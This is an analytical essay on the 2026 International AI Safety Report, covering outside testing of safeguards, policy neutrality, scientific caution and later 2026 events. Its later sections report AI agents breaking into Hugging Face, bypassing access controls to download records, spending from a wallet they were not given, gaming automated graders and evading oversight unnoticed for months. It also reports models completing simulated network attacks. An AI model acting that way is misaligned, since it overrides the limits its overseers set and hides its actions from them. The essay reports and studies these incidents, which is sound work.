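Suppose a regulator must decide whether to require companies to let outsiders test a model's safeguards before release. The regulator already knows that a company's own tests can miss hazards. The International AI Safety Report also gives reasons to expect that companies will not arrange enough outside testing on their own. A company that delays a release for more tests may lose customers to a less careful rival, and much of the harm from a bad release would fall on other people. Companies also have an uneven record of keeping voluntary promises. When a developer decides that the remaining risk is acceptable, there is no established way to check that decision before release.

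Independent review seems to help, but the evidence is weaker than a regulator might want. Bengio and colleagues write that people often consider a risk assessment more likely to identify risks when it includes independent review, though this describes opinion more than measured results. Outside red teams can notice things that a company's staff miss, but they often have less access to the model. Their results vary with who is on the team, the instructions they receive, how many rounds of attack they try and which tools the model can use. Some researchers doubt that red-teaming gives reproducible results at all. Outside testers also face the same gap between tests and real use as the company.

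These findings show that passing an outside test cannot certify that a model is safe, so this rule would not give a regulator certainty. Giving outsiders a few days with the public version of a product would add little. For an open-weight model, testers would have to try removing the safeguards, because some users will, and the company cannot recall the model once it is released. The findings therefore help more with designing a testing requirement than with deciding whether to have one.

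The decision itself depends on quantities that nobody has measured. Let *q* be the probability that a model has a serious weakness that the company missed, *d* the probability that outside testers find the weakness and the company then fixes it, *H* the harm it would otherwise cause, and *C* the cost of the testing, including delay. The requirement is worthwhile when

*qdH* > *C*.

If *q* is 10% and *d* is 50%, testing is worth up to 5% of the harm it might prevent. If the testers get poor access and *d* falls to 10%, it is worth at most 1%. These numbers are invented. The chapter gives reasons to think *q* is not negligible and *d* depends on access, but it doesn't estimate either.

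A regulator who believes that no benefit can justify some harms would reject this calculation and set a maximum acceptable risk instead. The findings offer little help with that either. The Key Update describes a lack of clear methods for defining acceptable levels of risk. Most companies' frameworks, unlike safety rules in aviation or nuclear power, do not use explicit numerical limits.

The drawbacks go beyond fees and delay. Digital Watch's *AI Safety at the Global Level Insights from Digital Ministers Of* (2026) is a transcript of a panel discussion about the Report in Delhi, where Josephine Teo, Singapore's minister for digital development, warned that badly targeted requirements could make citizens believe the government had protected them when it had not. A weak test that every model passed might have this effect. Adam Beaumont, director of Britain's AI Security Institute, said that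 no single place has enough safety and security researchers to do all the work, and he hoped to see many more independent evaluators.

The regulator also needs the legal power to make companies cooperate. The House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) lists ten gaps in Britain's arrangements for AI safety, including missing definitions of acceptable harm, no statutory power to obtain access to models and no independent verification of companies' safety claims. The AI Security Institute tests models, but it is not a regulator and relies on companies' voluntary cooperation. The committee concluded that the government, accountable to Parliament, must ultimately decide which risks society should accept.

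The business secretary, Jonathan Reynolds, has since rejected calls for a law requiring independent tests. According to Business Quarter's *Government resists mandatory frontier AI testing* (2026), he warned that Britain could lose access to technology developed overseas if it acted alone. He and the committee could agree on every finding about red-teaming and still disagree about the law, because his objection is about how foreign companies would respond to it. Bengio and colleagues mention that firms may relocate to avoid strict rules, but they do not estimate how likely a company is to withhold a model from a country that insists on testing it. No review of safeguards could settle how much access Britain should be willing to risk for better tests.

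### How readers turn findings into advice

Many readers have treated the comparisons as instructions. IISD replaced the Report's wording with something stronger, and so did CADE, a civil-society project on digital policy, in its summary *Second International AI Safety Report 2026 warns of expanding capabilities*.

| Wording in the 2026 edition | Reader's version |
|---|---|
| Layering "offers more robust risk management" | The Report "recommends layering multiple approaches" (IISD) |
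| Measures to build resilience "include strengthening critical infrastructure" | The Report "calls for strengthening critical infrastructure" (IISD) |
| Defence-in-depth "may be needed to prevent certain harmful outcomes" | Layered safeguards "will be necessary" (CADE) |

CADE adds in its next sentence that the Report does not propose specific policies, so people can evidently know this and still read recommendations into it. The Australian government also notes this on its page about the 2026 edition. It then lists the possible paths of AI progress up to 2030, from a plateau to dramatic acceleration, and infers a "further need" for policymakers and others to adopt appropriate risk management practices. An American news magazine also described the Report as recommending that companies and governments stack several safety measures.

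The foreword by India's technology minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, is milder. He writes that the Report "highlights practical approaches" to reducing serious failures and names three: model evaluations, thresholds for dangerous capabilities, and "if-then" commitments to take precautions agreed in advance. The chapter describes all three, along with dozens of others, from bug bounties to insurance, and makes clear how unreliable evaluations are. A reader who saw only the foreword might think the Report favours these three over the rest.

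Two lawyers at the firm Covington avoided this mistake when they summarised the same chapter on its blog, Inside Privacy. They wrote that the Report "points to the value of layering multiple safeguards", which is about as much as the evidence supports. They may have chosen their verbs more carefully than people writing for a general audience because their readers include in-house lawyers, who have to know whether a document imposes a duty.

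Alondra Nelson, a senior adviser to the Report and a former White House science official, said on the Delhi panel that the Report stops short of directing policy but is good at "making some nods to policy" at the end of each section, according to the Digital Watch transcript. She probably meant the passages headed "Challenges for policymakers". The one on technical safeguards states that governments have to decide whether and how to support research on safeguards and their adoption. The one on risk management practices raises the question of which risks to prioritize and who is best placed to deal with them.

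Such passages mostly identify decisions without making them, though some lean toward one option. In the passage on resilience, Bengio and colleagues note that investment is limited relative to the potential scale of the risks and that AI developers have little incentive to provide more. A minister who reads this will probably think of spending public money. Elsewhere in the same section, the Report mentions other options, including tax credits, insurance and making companies liable for harm.

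Nelson drew conclusions that are not in the Report. She told the panel that "we all know what needs to be done", hoped the evidence would give politicians "stronger political spines", and named guardrails and regulation as the next step. She was entitled to give her own views, but her remarks show how naturally a sympathetic reader moves from the findings to a policy.

### Do the comparisons break the mandate?

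A comparison becomes a recommendation only with the help of further premises. For layering, the full argument would run roughly as follows:

1. Combining safeguards makes harmful failures less likely.
2. The reduction in harm is worth the cost of the extra safeguards.
3. No other use of the same money and effort would do more good.
4. Therefore developers should combine safeguards.

Bengio and colleagues assert the first premise. Readers supply the second and third, usually without noticing, because hardly anyone favours harmful failures and adding another filter sounds like a small burden. Readers stop supplying such premises when a goal is more controversial. The same chapter reports that open-weight models are easier to study and adapt than closed ones, but that their safeguards are easier to remove. Neither IISD nor Inside Privacy took these comparisons as advice for or against publishing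 a model's weights, presumably because people plainly disagree about how to weigh research against misuse.

The Report's comparisons of safeguards do not breach its policy-neutral mandate, because they amount to conditional statements of the form "if you want fewer failures, this will help". Without such statements, an assessment would contain little useful information about safeguards. A government that cares more about cost or companies' freedom can accept the finding that layering safeguards helps prevent failures and still decline to require it.

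One sentence, in the section on open-weight models, does come close to breaching the Report's neutrality on policy. Bengio and colleagues write there that developers "should not release models without evaluating risks", using both the methods for closed models and additional tests. This is hard to reconcile with the conclusion, which describes the Report as "not prescriptive about what should be done". A defender could call the sentence a conditional statement and not a policy recommendation, because it opens with "To avoid catastrophic harm" and addresses companies, but a government considering compulsory evaluations could still fairly quote it in support. Bengio and colleagues could have written instead that additional tests may reveal dangers that the usual ones miss, which is all that their evidence requires.

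The passage on auditing has a subtler problem, because it presents only the case in favor. Bengio and colleagues report that researchers have argued for third-party audits as a remedy for the weaknesses of voluntary self-governance, citing six works and giving no objection alongside them. Reporting this argument doesn't amount to endorsing it, but a reader learns only that experts want audits. The passage on international coordination is more even-handed, covering the benefits as well as costs such as slow negotiations and less room for countries to experiment. The same treatment of audits would have helped the regulator in the example above, who needs to know what can go wrong with them.

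Stephen Clare, one of the Report's two lead writers, and Scott Singer, a member of its writing group, also co-wrote *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on the choices California faces in implementing Senate Bill 53. They evidently think that experts on the evidence can also discuss what to do about it. In the International AI Safety Report, though, they write for governments that have not agreed on what they want safeguards to achieve, and it is up to those governments to supply the missing premises.

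## Does scientific caution make the Report understate danger?

On 20 February 2026, about two weeks after the second full edition came out, Bengio told the panel in Delhi that, to be rigorous, scientists who put something official in writing "should only be claiming things that they're totally sure about", according to the Digital Watch transcript. He thought this especially important when policymakers will use the information, because nobody wants them to act on false claims. He added that there are many opinions about AI because it affects people's interests, and that every expert can be biased, himself included. His remedy is a group of people who catch one another making claims they could not defend very strongly.

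This standard helps make the International AI Safety Report credible. It might also make the Report understate danger, because some of the most severe AI risks are also among the least certain.

### What can scientists be totally sure about?

Bengio's standard, taken literally, would rule out most warnings, because nobody is totally sure that AI will escape human control or help somebody build a biological weapon. Under the threshold rule set out earlier, a scientist who insists on complete certainty is acting as if no missed danger could be bad enough to justify risking a mistaken warning.

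As Betz argued, scientists can still be certain of weaker claims. When the UN panel released its preliminary report in July 2026, Xinhua reported Bengio as saying that science "currently cannot guarantee" that increasingly capable AI will not cause catastrophic harm. That warning probably meets his own standard, because it describes what scientists know today and makes no prediction. But it would be equally true whether the probability of catastrophe were 1% or 40%, so it is little help in deciding whether to act.

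A range of estimates would be more useful. Suppose ten experts put the probability of some disaster at anything from 1% to 40%. Even if a report's writers doubted every figure in that range, they could be totally sure that the experts gave those answers. Bengio and colleagues partly do this in the 2026 edition, writing that expert opinion on the likelihood of losing control of AI "varies greatly", and that some experts find it implausible while others find it likely enough to deserve attention. But they attach no numbers to either opinion, so an official cannot tell whether the second group means one in ten or one in a thousand.

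The writers do not follow the standard literally, and the Report is better for it. In a table on cybercrime, Bengio and colleagues judge that AI is "very likely" to have contributed to the recent growth in phishing and deepfakes, and that its contribution to data and password theft appears limited. Either judgement could be false. They also tell policymakers that managing a possible loss of control "could require substantial advance preparation despite existing uncertainties". Earlier in the Delhi session, Bengio himself urged people to prepare for all the scenarios that scientists consider plausible. He probably meant "totally sure" as a warning against overclaiming, not as a rule that scientists may mention a danger only once it is certain.

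A separate problem is that the standard should cover reassuring claims as well as alarming ones, yet several reassuring claims in the 2026 edition are remarkably firm. Bengio and colleagues write that AI systems "cannot yet" carry out cyberattacks autonomously, and that long-term autonomous operation is "not yet feasible". To be sure of either, they would have to know that testers had drawn the best possible performance out of every model, including those that companies had not released. But they note in the same chapter that tests can fail to bring out a model's real abilities, and that outsiders have reportedly got more hacking ability out of some models than pre-release tests had measured. The evidence supported a weaker statement, that no published test had shown these abilities.

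### The climate precedent

Climate scientists have had longer to find out whether caution distorts their warnings. In *Climate change prediction*, Brysse, Oreskes and colleagues (2013) reviewed studies that compared earlier predictions, mostly from the IPCC's assessments of the physical science, with what later happened. They found that scientists had underestimated several important effects of global warming and overestimated effects less often. Brysse and colleagues called this tendency "erring on the side of least drama".

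One of the comparisons was Rahmstorf, Cazenave and colleagues (2007), *Recent Climate Observations Compared to Projections*. Satellites showed the sea rising by about 3.3 millimetres a year between 1993 and 2006, while the IPCC's best estimate in 2001 had been less than 2 millimetres. Temperatures also rose but stayed within the projected range, near the top.

Brysse and colleagues suggested that the cause is scientists' admiration for qualities such as restraint, scepticism and moderation in one another. Dramatic claims look unscientific, so scientists require more evidence before making them than they do for dull ones. Bengio's group of mutual critics could have the same effect, because reviewers looking for overstatements will seldom object that a warning is missing.

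The West Antarctic ice sheet was one of their main cases. In 2007 the IPCC projected that the sea would rise by 18 to 59 centimetres by the end of the century. These figures left out future rapid changes in ice-sheet flow, because scientists could not yet model them well enough. The IPCC disclosed the omission, but a hurried reader could easily have taken 59 centimetres as the worst case, when it covered only the processes that scientists felt able to estimate.

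Later evidence complicates this account. In *Evaluating the Performance of Past Climate Model Projections*, Hausfather, Drake and colleagues (2020) checked 17 projections of global temperature published between 1970 and 2007. Ten were consistent with the warming that followed, and the number rose to 14 after accounting for differences between assumed and actual emissions and other influences on the climate. Models have sometimes overestimated warming. The IPCC's fifth assessment reported that 111 of 114 model runs showed more warming between 1998 and 2012 than was observed.

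Even the projections of sea level look better over a longer period. *Evaluating IPCC Projections of Global Sea-Level Change From the Pre-Satellite Era* (Törnqvist, Conrad and colleagues, 2025) found that the sea rose by about 9 centimetres over the 30 years from the mid-1990s, compared with the IPCC's projection of about 8. The projected total was nearly right, although the IPCC had underestimated the ice sheets' contribution.

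The psychological explanation is also hard to test. An estimate may be too low because scientists fear looking alarmist or because their models lack a process that nobody understands yet, and the size of the error does not show which. Scientists have predicted global temperature fairly well but have tended to underestimate the melting of ice, which they understood less well, so the record does not show that scientists understate danger in general.

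The risks from AI are more like the ice sheets than like global temperature, because researchers have no well-tested model of how an AI system comes to deceive its users or evade a safeguard. It is therefore reasonable to suspect that the International AI Safety Report errs on the side of least drama. But this doesn't show that it does, since Brysse and colleagues were writing about climate scientists, more than a decade before the Report's first full edition.

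### Should evidence come before regulation?

A related criticism concerns what governments do with cautious findings. Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, object to calls for holding AI regulation to a high standard of evidence. They value evidence and want more of it. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Researchers do not collect evidence about AI risks evenly. Companies control much of the information, and harms that are familiar or easy to measure get more study than new or diffuse ones.
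2. A government that regulates only on strong evidence will therefore neglect some risks systematically, whether or not they are serious.
3. Industries have an interest in keeping the standard high. Tobacco companies in the 1960s and fossil fuel companies in the 1980s asked for more evidence as a way of delaying regulation.
4. So the first aim of AI regulation should be to produce the missing evidence.

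They list 15 regulatory goals that would help, including independent risk assessments and incident reporting. Such rules require a company to gather and disclose information but don't restrict what it builds. A government can therefore justify them on weaker evidence of danger than it would need for a ban.

Five months later, Bommasani, Arora and colleagues (2025) defended evidence-based policy in *Science*, in *Advancing science- and evidence-based AI policy*. They argue that evidence should inform policy and that policy should also help generate evidence. They would encourage companies to test models before release and publish more about their safety practices. They also want better monitoring of harm after release and legal protection for outside researchers who look for flaws.

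The two groups therefore agree on a good deal, including that governments should not wait passively for evidence. They differ mainly in emphasis, and the difference matters most for rules that restrict what companies may build or release. Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell do not find a lack of evidence very reassuring when the people with access to it have reasons not to look for it or publish it. Defenders of evidence-based policy can reply that a restriction adopted on weak evidence may not work. For example, if a government had rushed to make developers use unlearning before publishing a model's weights, the law would now require a technique that users can easily undo.

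Stephen Casper and Rishi Bommasani, who represent opposite sides of this debate, were both in the writing group for the 2026 edition. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* criticizes people who demand proof before regulation. The International AI Safety Report does not demand such proof, and its evidence dilemma includes the risks of waiting. It has also discussed loss of control since the interim edition, when support for that concern was mostly theoretical. In Transformer's *Yoshua Bengio*, an interview for the launch of the 2026 edition, Bengio said that several concerns "were only theoretical until this year". A strict demand for evidence would have kept those concerns out of the earlier editions.

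The criticism applies to some uses of the Report. A minister who prefers not to regulate can quote its finding that current systems lack the capabilities needed for loss of control and leave out the passage on advance preparation. The writers cannot prevent this, but they can avoid stating reassuring findings more firmly than the evidence allows.

### The Report and the events of 2026

The 2026 edition covers evidence published before December 2025, so it can be tested against a year of later events. The test is rough, because a handful of findings cannot reveal a general bias the way decades of climate data might.

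| Finding in the 2026 edition | Later development | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Agents reliably complete some coding tasks that take a person half an hour | Models carry out network attacks that take them many hours | Out of date |
| AI "cannot yet" carry out cyberattacks autonomously | Models did so in simulations in April and, against a better-defended network, in November | Out of date, and too firm |
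| Nobody has reported an AI system conducting an end-to-end attack in the real world | OpenAI's agents breached the company Hugging Face in July | Out of date |
| Current systems lack the capabilities for loss of control | Agents broke rules on live systems, but people kept or regained control | Correctly hedged |
| When models try to undermine oversight, they typically fail or people detect it | Several agents succeeded, and OpenAI noticed months later | Probably wrong |

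#### Cyberattacks

Bengio and colleagues had good reasons for thinking that AI could not yet attack a network by itself. One system they describe placed in the top 3% in a hacking contest for high-school students but solved no problems in a professional one. In longer attacks, models issued irrelevant commands, lost track of what they had done and could not recover from simple errors. In the most automated real attack they knew of, which an AI developer disclosed in November 2025, AI did 80% to 90% of the work, but people still made the critical decisions. Adam Beaumont also said in Delhi in February that his institute was not yet seeing full autonomy.

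This changed within weeks. According to the AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), the institute reported in April that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the institute's simulated attack on a small, weakly defended company network. A model from a second company, OpenAI, later completed one of the institute's multi-step attack simulations, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*.

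The institute then built a harder test called Zero Energy. It is a cyber range, a simulated network on which people or models can practise attacks. Unlike the institute's earlier ranges, it contained no deliberate weakness for models to find. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the institute spent five months designing, building and securing the range with a security firm, and that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reviewed the design.

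| Model | Runs in which it broke in | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | All 11 that finished | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | All 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

To break in, both GPT-6 models came up with theories, tested them, and wrote or fixed whatever software they needed. This was new to the institute's ranges, and the institute's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, wrote that he and his colleagues had expected the range to last much longer. Even specialists with early access to the models were surprised, so it would be harsh to blame the International AI Safety Report for not foreseeing the result.

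The result has limits. The AI Security Institute switched off the models' safeguards against hacking, and its *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) cautions that the scores do not reflect performance with those safeguards on, as in public use. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) points out that no security team was watching the network and that a setup error gave the model a head start. In another outside test, reported in Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, GPT-6 Astra solved 39% of the challenges rated "hard", compared with 17% for GPT-5.6 Sol, but neither model solved any in the top category.

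The finding should now be that some models can break into a well-secured network by themselves if nobody is defending it. The original was probably true of defended networks when Bengio and colleagues wrote it, since even GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI was still testing in June 2026, never got into Zero Energy. The word "yet" signalled that things could change, but not whether that would take two months or ten years. A security agency deciding how quickly to strengthen its defences needed to know the timing more than anything else in the passage.

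Readers could more easily correct the figure for coding tasks, because the Report also gives a trend. Bengio and colleagues write that the length of task agents can handle had doubled about every seven months since 2019. Extending that trend from half an hour gives tasks of about an hour and 40 minutes by late November 2026. The times for Zero Energy are not directly comparable, because they measure how long the model worked rather than how long a person would have needed. But a model that could handle only short tasks could not have finished such an attack.

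#### Agents that broke the rules

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI had missed or failed to act on several earlier signs that its models were exploiting security flaws and escaping from their test environments, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). Bengio and colleagues were thinking mainly of criminals and states that use AI for attacks. This breach had no human attacker, so it is an unusual but worrying counterexample to their finding about real attacks.

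OpenAI then set up a page to disclose such cases. *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (Forlini, 2026) reported that the page listed 19 by 16 October, most of them from May or June. In one, a government website blocked a model that was looking for data on hospital beds. The model bypassed the access controls and downloaded 24 years of records, although its written reasoning included repeated questions about whether this was ethical. In another, a model found a cryptocurrency wallet that the testers had not given it and made a payment from it. Its reasoning described the funds as "effectively abandoned".

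None of this amounts to loss of control as Bengio and colleagues define it, which requires that regaining control be impossible or extremely costly. OpenAI has since tightened its security and blocked models from the live internet during training and testing. These incidents therefore do not contradict the finding that current systems could not cause a loss of control. Bengio and colleagues also sensibly hedged that finding, adding that the relevant abilities were improving and that nobody could say when they would become dangerous.

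The 2026 edition had also identified a likely cause, warning that more capable systems are more likely to discover unwanted behaviour that their training mistakenly rewards. In an essay in September, Bengio suggested that this had happened at OpenAI. If an automated grader fails to detect that a model cheated, it rewards the model, which makes cheating more likely in future. The hospital case partly fits this explanation, because the grader marked some of the model's responses correct.

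Another of the Report's sentences looks weaker now than when it was published. Bengio and colleagues wrote that when models show the behaviours that could contribute to loss of control, "they typically fail in basic ways or are detected". That may have been a fair description of the laboratory studies they based it on, but it was flawed as a general claim from the start. Researchers can count only the cases they notice, so the studies would not have recorded any model that evaded oversight successfully. The incidents at OpenAI show how long a case can go unnoticed. The four that the company added in October all dated from June, but it did not learn of three of them until August or September.

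These delays support one part of Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell's argument. The evidence existed in June, but it was in OpenAI's own records, so no reviewer of published research could have cited it. Even a careful review of the literature will miss dangers that a company has not noticed or not yet disclosed. A duty to report incidents would shorten part of the delay, but companies cannot report incidents they have not detected.

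The comparison gives only limited support to the claim that the Report is too cautious. Most of the findings that became outdated had understated what AI could do, but mainly because the field moved quickly. The clearest mistake was a reassurance that the evidence could not support, which Bengio's standard of certainty would have ruled out if applied strictly.

### Would more frequent updates help?

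Delay can make a report understate AI's abilities even if its writers are not cautious at all. The evidence in the 2026 edition was about two months old on publication. If an ability doubles every seven months, a figure that old is about 18% too low. By the time the next annual edition appears, the figure is 14 months old and is only a quarter of the true value. Delay can also make a report overstate danger, since an old figure may exaggerate how easily attackers get past safeguards. But the chair does not expect the two effects to cancel out. At the launch of the 2026 edition, he told Transformer that AI was still advancing much faster than the ability to manage its risks.

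The Key Updates were a sensible response to this. In Delhi, Alondra Nelson said that the team was getting closer to providing information in real time. But both updates came out shortly before a full edition that would have covered the same developments. No update seems to have appeared in the ten months since, although in that time models began to complete simulated attacks and OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. A short update in May could have corrected the finding on autonomous cyberattacks, and one in September could have covered the breach.

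An update published quickly would get less review than a full edition, so it would contain more mistakes. A full edition goes through several rounds of review by outside specialists, the Expert Advisory Panel, senior advisers, companies and civil society groups, and each round can catch false claims. A serious mistake could damage the Report's credibility more than being out of date does. The risk would be smaller if an update covered only a few findings that recent events had clearly made out of date.

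Readers who need the latest results can also get them elsewhere. The AI Security Institute finished testing GPT-6.2 Astra on 13 November 2026 and published the results 18 days later. No international assessment is likely to match that speed, and it doesn't need to if readers can tell how soon its findings may be out of date. Instead of "cannot yet", Bengio and colleagues could have written that no published test had shown a fully autonomous attack by November 2025, and that the relevant abilities were improving so fast that readers should check again within months. That wording would have been no less certain, and it would still have been true in December 2026.

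## Is the Report too alarming?

Ciarán Seoighe, Ireland's nominee to the Expert Advisory Panel, thought the interim edition erred in the opposite direction. He and the other members saw a near-final draft in 2024, and his are the only objections on record. Bengio printed them on a page headed "Differing views".

Seoighe found the general tone "excessively negative". He acknowledged that the draft described the future of AI as undecided, but thought its language could suggest that humanity's prospects are bleak whatever anyone does, which might weaken its effect on policymakers. Here he is concerned with how readers will react and does not dispute any particular finding. The worry is reasonable, because an official who thinks disaster is unavoidable has little reason to pay for safeguards. Climate researchers have had the same worry. *Communications*, Pearce and Lindemer's chapter on how the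 IPCC presents its work, cites a claim by Boykoff and Pearman that talk of a 12-year deadline on climate change causes fear and disengagement.

The interim edition is hopeful in places. Its conclusion lists education, medicine, research and productivity as promising areas before turning to mass unemployment, terrorism and loss of control, and it says that nothing about the future of AI is inevitable. But it also claims that "the precautionary principle implies an urgent need to broker consensus" and to put resources into dealing with the risks, which goes further than a summary of evidence should. The precautionary principle holds, roughly, that a serious possible harm can justify action before anyone has proved that it will happen. A government more worried about needless restrictions could reject the principle without getting any fact wrong. The claim therefore rests on a judgement about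 how much caution to show, which the same edition leaves to policymakers.

Seoighe, the panel member who thought the tone too negative, also wanted the Report to cover more kinds of harm. In a second note, he asked for future editions to assess the effects of generative AI on information, education and democracy, and to cover regulatory as well as technical ways of reducing the harm. He called the lack of attention to human rights assessments a significant omission.

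People who call the Report alarming can mean different things. They may object that it covers risks and leaves out benefits, that it gives speculative harms the same weight as documented ones, or that its focus on the most advanced models draws attention away from people AI is already harming. A good reply to one objection may not answer the others.

### Risks without benefits

A government deciding whether to restrict AI needs to know what people would lose, and much of that loss would be the benefits of AI. In the earlier threshold calculation, a risk assessment helps readers estimate *p*, the probability of a danger, and *b*, the loss from missing it, but it helps little with *a*, the loss from a false alarm.

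Suppose ministers think a missed danger would be nine times as bad as a false alarm, so they act when the probability of danger exceeds 10%. They then learn that needless restrictions would delay important new medicines, which makes a false alarm three times as bad as they had assumed. A missed danger is now only three times as bad as a false alarm, so their threshold rises to 25%. If they had read only about risks, they would have kept the 10% threshold, even though everything they read was true.

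Bengio's reply is in the summary of the interim edition, which states that the report focused on risks and did not aim to assess the benefits comprehensively. The report therefore doesn't mislead anyone, but ministers still have to get their estimate of *a* from somewhere else. They should find material easily, since AI companies constantly advertise the benefits of their products. There is also now an official source, the UN's scientific panel, which has to assess opportunities as well as risks, according to its *FAQ*.

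A report on the risks of AI can leave out the benefits without being alarmist, just as an air-accident report can leave out the benefits of flying. Readers could mistake it for an assessment of AI as a whole, but the title *International AI Safety Report* makes clear that it is about safety.

### Disputed dangers beside documented harms

Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, has called concerns that AI could threaten humanity's existence "complete B.S." The researcher Joe Bak-Coleman describes claims that AI is poised to destroy humanity as "crank" in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* (2026). Neither was talking about the Report, but if they are right that the most extreme scenarios are baseless, a scientific review that discusses them alongside fraud and deepfakes makes them look respectable.

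The length of the sections in the interim edition gives this criticism some support. Loss of control takes up about three pages, while privacy and the harm that fake content does to individuals get about one page each. A reader judging by length would not guess that the two shorter sections cover harms that already occur.

Page counts are a crude measure, though, because a disputed risk takes more explaining than an obvious one. The wording does distinguish disputed risks from obvious ones. The conclusion of the interim edition describes deepfakes, scams and biased outputs as "already causing harm today", and treats terrorism and loss of control as possibilities whose likelihood and timing experts dispute. Bengio conceded in his closing note that the next edition should sometimes be more explicit about how compelling particular studies are. In 2026 he and his colleagues wrote that opinion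 on the likelihood of losing control "varies greatly", which is true whether LeCun or Hinton turns out to be right. Leaving the subject out would have meant deciding that LeCun was right and that the two people who shared his prize were not worth hearing.

Part of what was speculative here has since been documented. The UN's *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026) announced the scientific panel's first thematic brief, on the breach of Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents. The panel found that the way companies now train agents can produce ones that pursue goals nobody gave them, break safety rules they understand and hide what they have done. But the brief separates what the incident shows from what might happen with more capable agents, and it does not predict a severe loss of control. LeCun could accept every fact about the breach and still think the larger fear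 is nonsense, so he would have little to object to in an assessment that keeps the facts separate from the extrapolation.

### Frontier risks and present harms

Other critics are concerned more with the topics that catastrophic risks displace than with whether those risks are real. In *UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence*, Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026) ask why the UN panel emphasized frontier AI and catastrophic risk and covered the harms and inequalities that existing systems produce in much less depth. They note that these priorities mirror the research interests of some of the panel's most prominent members, though they say they do not doubt those members' integrity. They object that the panel never explained how it ranked its topics, so readers cannot tell whether the ranking reflects the importance of the risks or the composition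 of the panel.

Tucker and colleagues also worry that describing existing laws as unfit for frontier models may push governments to improvise recklessly. Their example is a US export-control directive of June 2026 that forced Anthropic to disable two of its models worldwide for 18 days. The directive shows that a government can overreact, but not that a scientific assessment will make it do so. It came before the UN panel had published anything.

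Much of this also applies to the International AI Safety Report, especially now that the 2026 edition has dropped bias and privacy. The writers did give reasons for the narrower scope, whereas Tucker and colleagues found none in the UN panel's report. They also kept a good deal about harm that is already happening. According to Transformer, the 2026 edition covers deepfakes, manipulation, job losses and "AI psychosis" (delusions that some users develop in long exchanges with chatbots).

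The critics offer no measurements of whether attention to one group of risks reduces attention to another. Some safeguards would help with both groups. Incident reporting, for instance, could reveal a biased benefits system as well as an escaped agent. But a small ministry has limited time, and a report's scope affects which risks its readers think of first. Of the three complaints, this one is the hardest to answer from the text, because the Report has no chapter on bias and careful wording about loss of control doesn't make up for that.

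### Sceptics among the contributors

Defenders of the Report can point to the range of views among the people who helped to produce it. The senior advisers to the interim edition included Arvind Narayanan, a Princeton computer scientist, and his frequent co-author Sayash Kapoor joined the writing group for the 2025 edition. The two are probably the best-known academic sceptics about sudden AI catastrophe. They argue that AI is a "normal technology", whose effects will spread over decades as electricity's did. The interim writing group also included Deborah Raji, then at Mozilla, who is known for exposing bias in facial recognition software. The advisers also included Stuart Russell and Paul Christiano, who are more worried about catastrophe.

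This shows that Bengio, who chose the writers, did not choose only people who agree with him, and that informed sceptics considered the project worth their time. They would have been well placed to object to an exaggerated claim before publication.

Sceptics such as Narayanan contributed to the Report, but this does not show that they endorse it. A disclaimer in the interim edition states that the text does not represent the views of any particular individual in the writing or advisory groups, and the contributors wrote that they continued to disagree on questions "minor and major". The chair has the final say and can overrule an adviser's comments. The list of contributors also does not show who wrote which section. Narayanan's presence is therefore weak evidence that the Report gives sceptics' views the right weight, though it is good evidence against the charge that the Report ignores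 them.

### Can a campaigner chair a neutral report?

*Professor Yoshua Bengio's speech at the UN Security Council*, given in September 2026, described AI companies and a handful of countries as "taking reckless risks with humanity's fate". Bengio named three global threats: catastrophic misuse, concentration of power and loss of control. He then called for specific policies, some of which the Report's 2026 edition also discusses, in very different language.

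| Subject | 2026 edition | Bengio's speech |
|---|---|---|
| The danger | Current systems lack the capabilities for loss of control | The dangers are "real and imminent" |
| Evidence of safety | Governments could require it before a release | Developers "must demonstrate" safety before training and before deployment |
| Insurance | One option among several | Governments should make liability insurance compulsory |
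| Overall stance | "not prescriptive about what should be done" | Governments should license frontier AI, as they do medicine, aviation and nuclear energy |

Some of the difference comes from timing, because the agents misbehaved over the summer, between the two texts. Bengio may also have meant that misbehaviour by "dangers", more than a future loss of control. He added that the future "remains uncertain and debated".

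A fairer comparison is with the UN panel's brief, which appeared two days before Bengio published the speech and dealt with the same events. In the press release, speaking as co-chair, he said only that the conditions for loss of control had come together in a real system and that this raised "serious questions" about how companies train agents. He did not mention licences or insurance. The release is not reassuring, since it also describes the traditional model of safeguarding as "unravelling", but it does not recommend specific laws.

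Bengio sometimes specifies that he is speaking as a researcher and not as chair. He did so when the 2026 edition came out, telling Transformer that it was in countries' rational interest to reach an international agreement, as they had on nuclear risks. He also spoke as a researcher when he admitted that he did not know whether researchers would solve alignment, the problem of making AI pursue the goals its developers intend, before AI transforms society. But he did not specify his role when he said that slow progress on safeguards "puts the ball in the hands of the policymakers", and a version of that remark became the headline. In July, UN News (2026) interviewed him as co-chair of the UN panel, and he judged existing policy in that official role, saying that "we don't have the right national or even international governance tools".

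The published text of the Security Council speech mentions neither the Report nor the UN panel, so the ambassadors had to work out for themselves in which capacity he was speaking. He may no longer have been the Report's chair, because Kahl (2026), in *One Expert, Many Seats*, found that his last documented term ended on 31 March 2026 and could not identify a renewal. He was still co-chair of the UN panel, which under its mandate does not prescribe policy.

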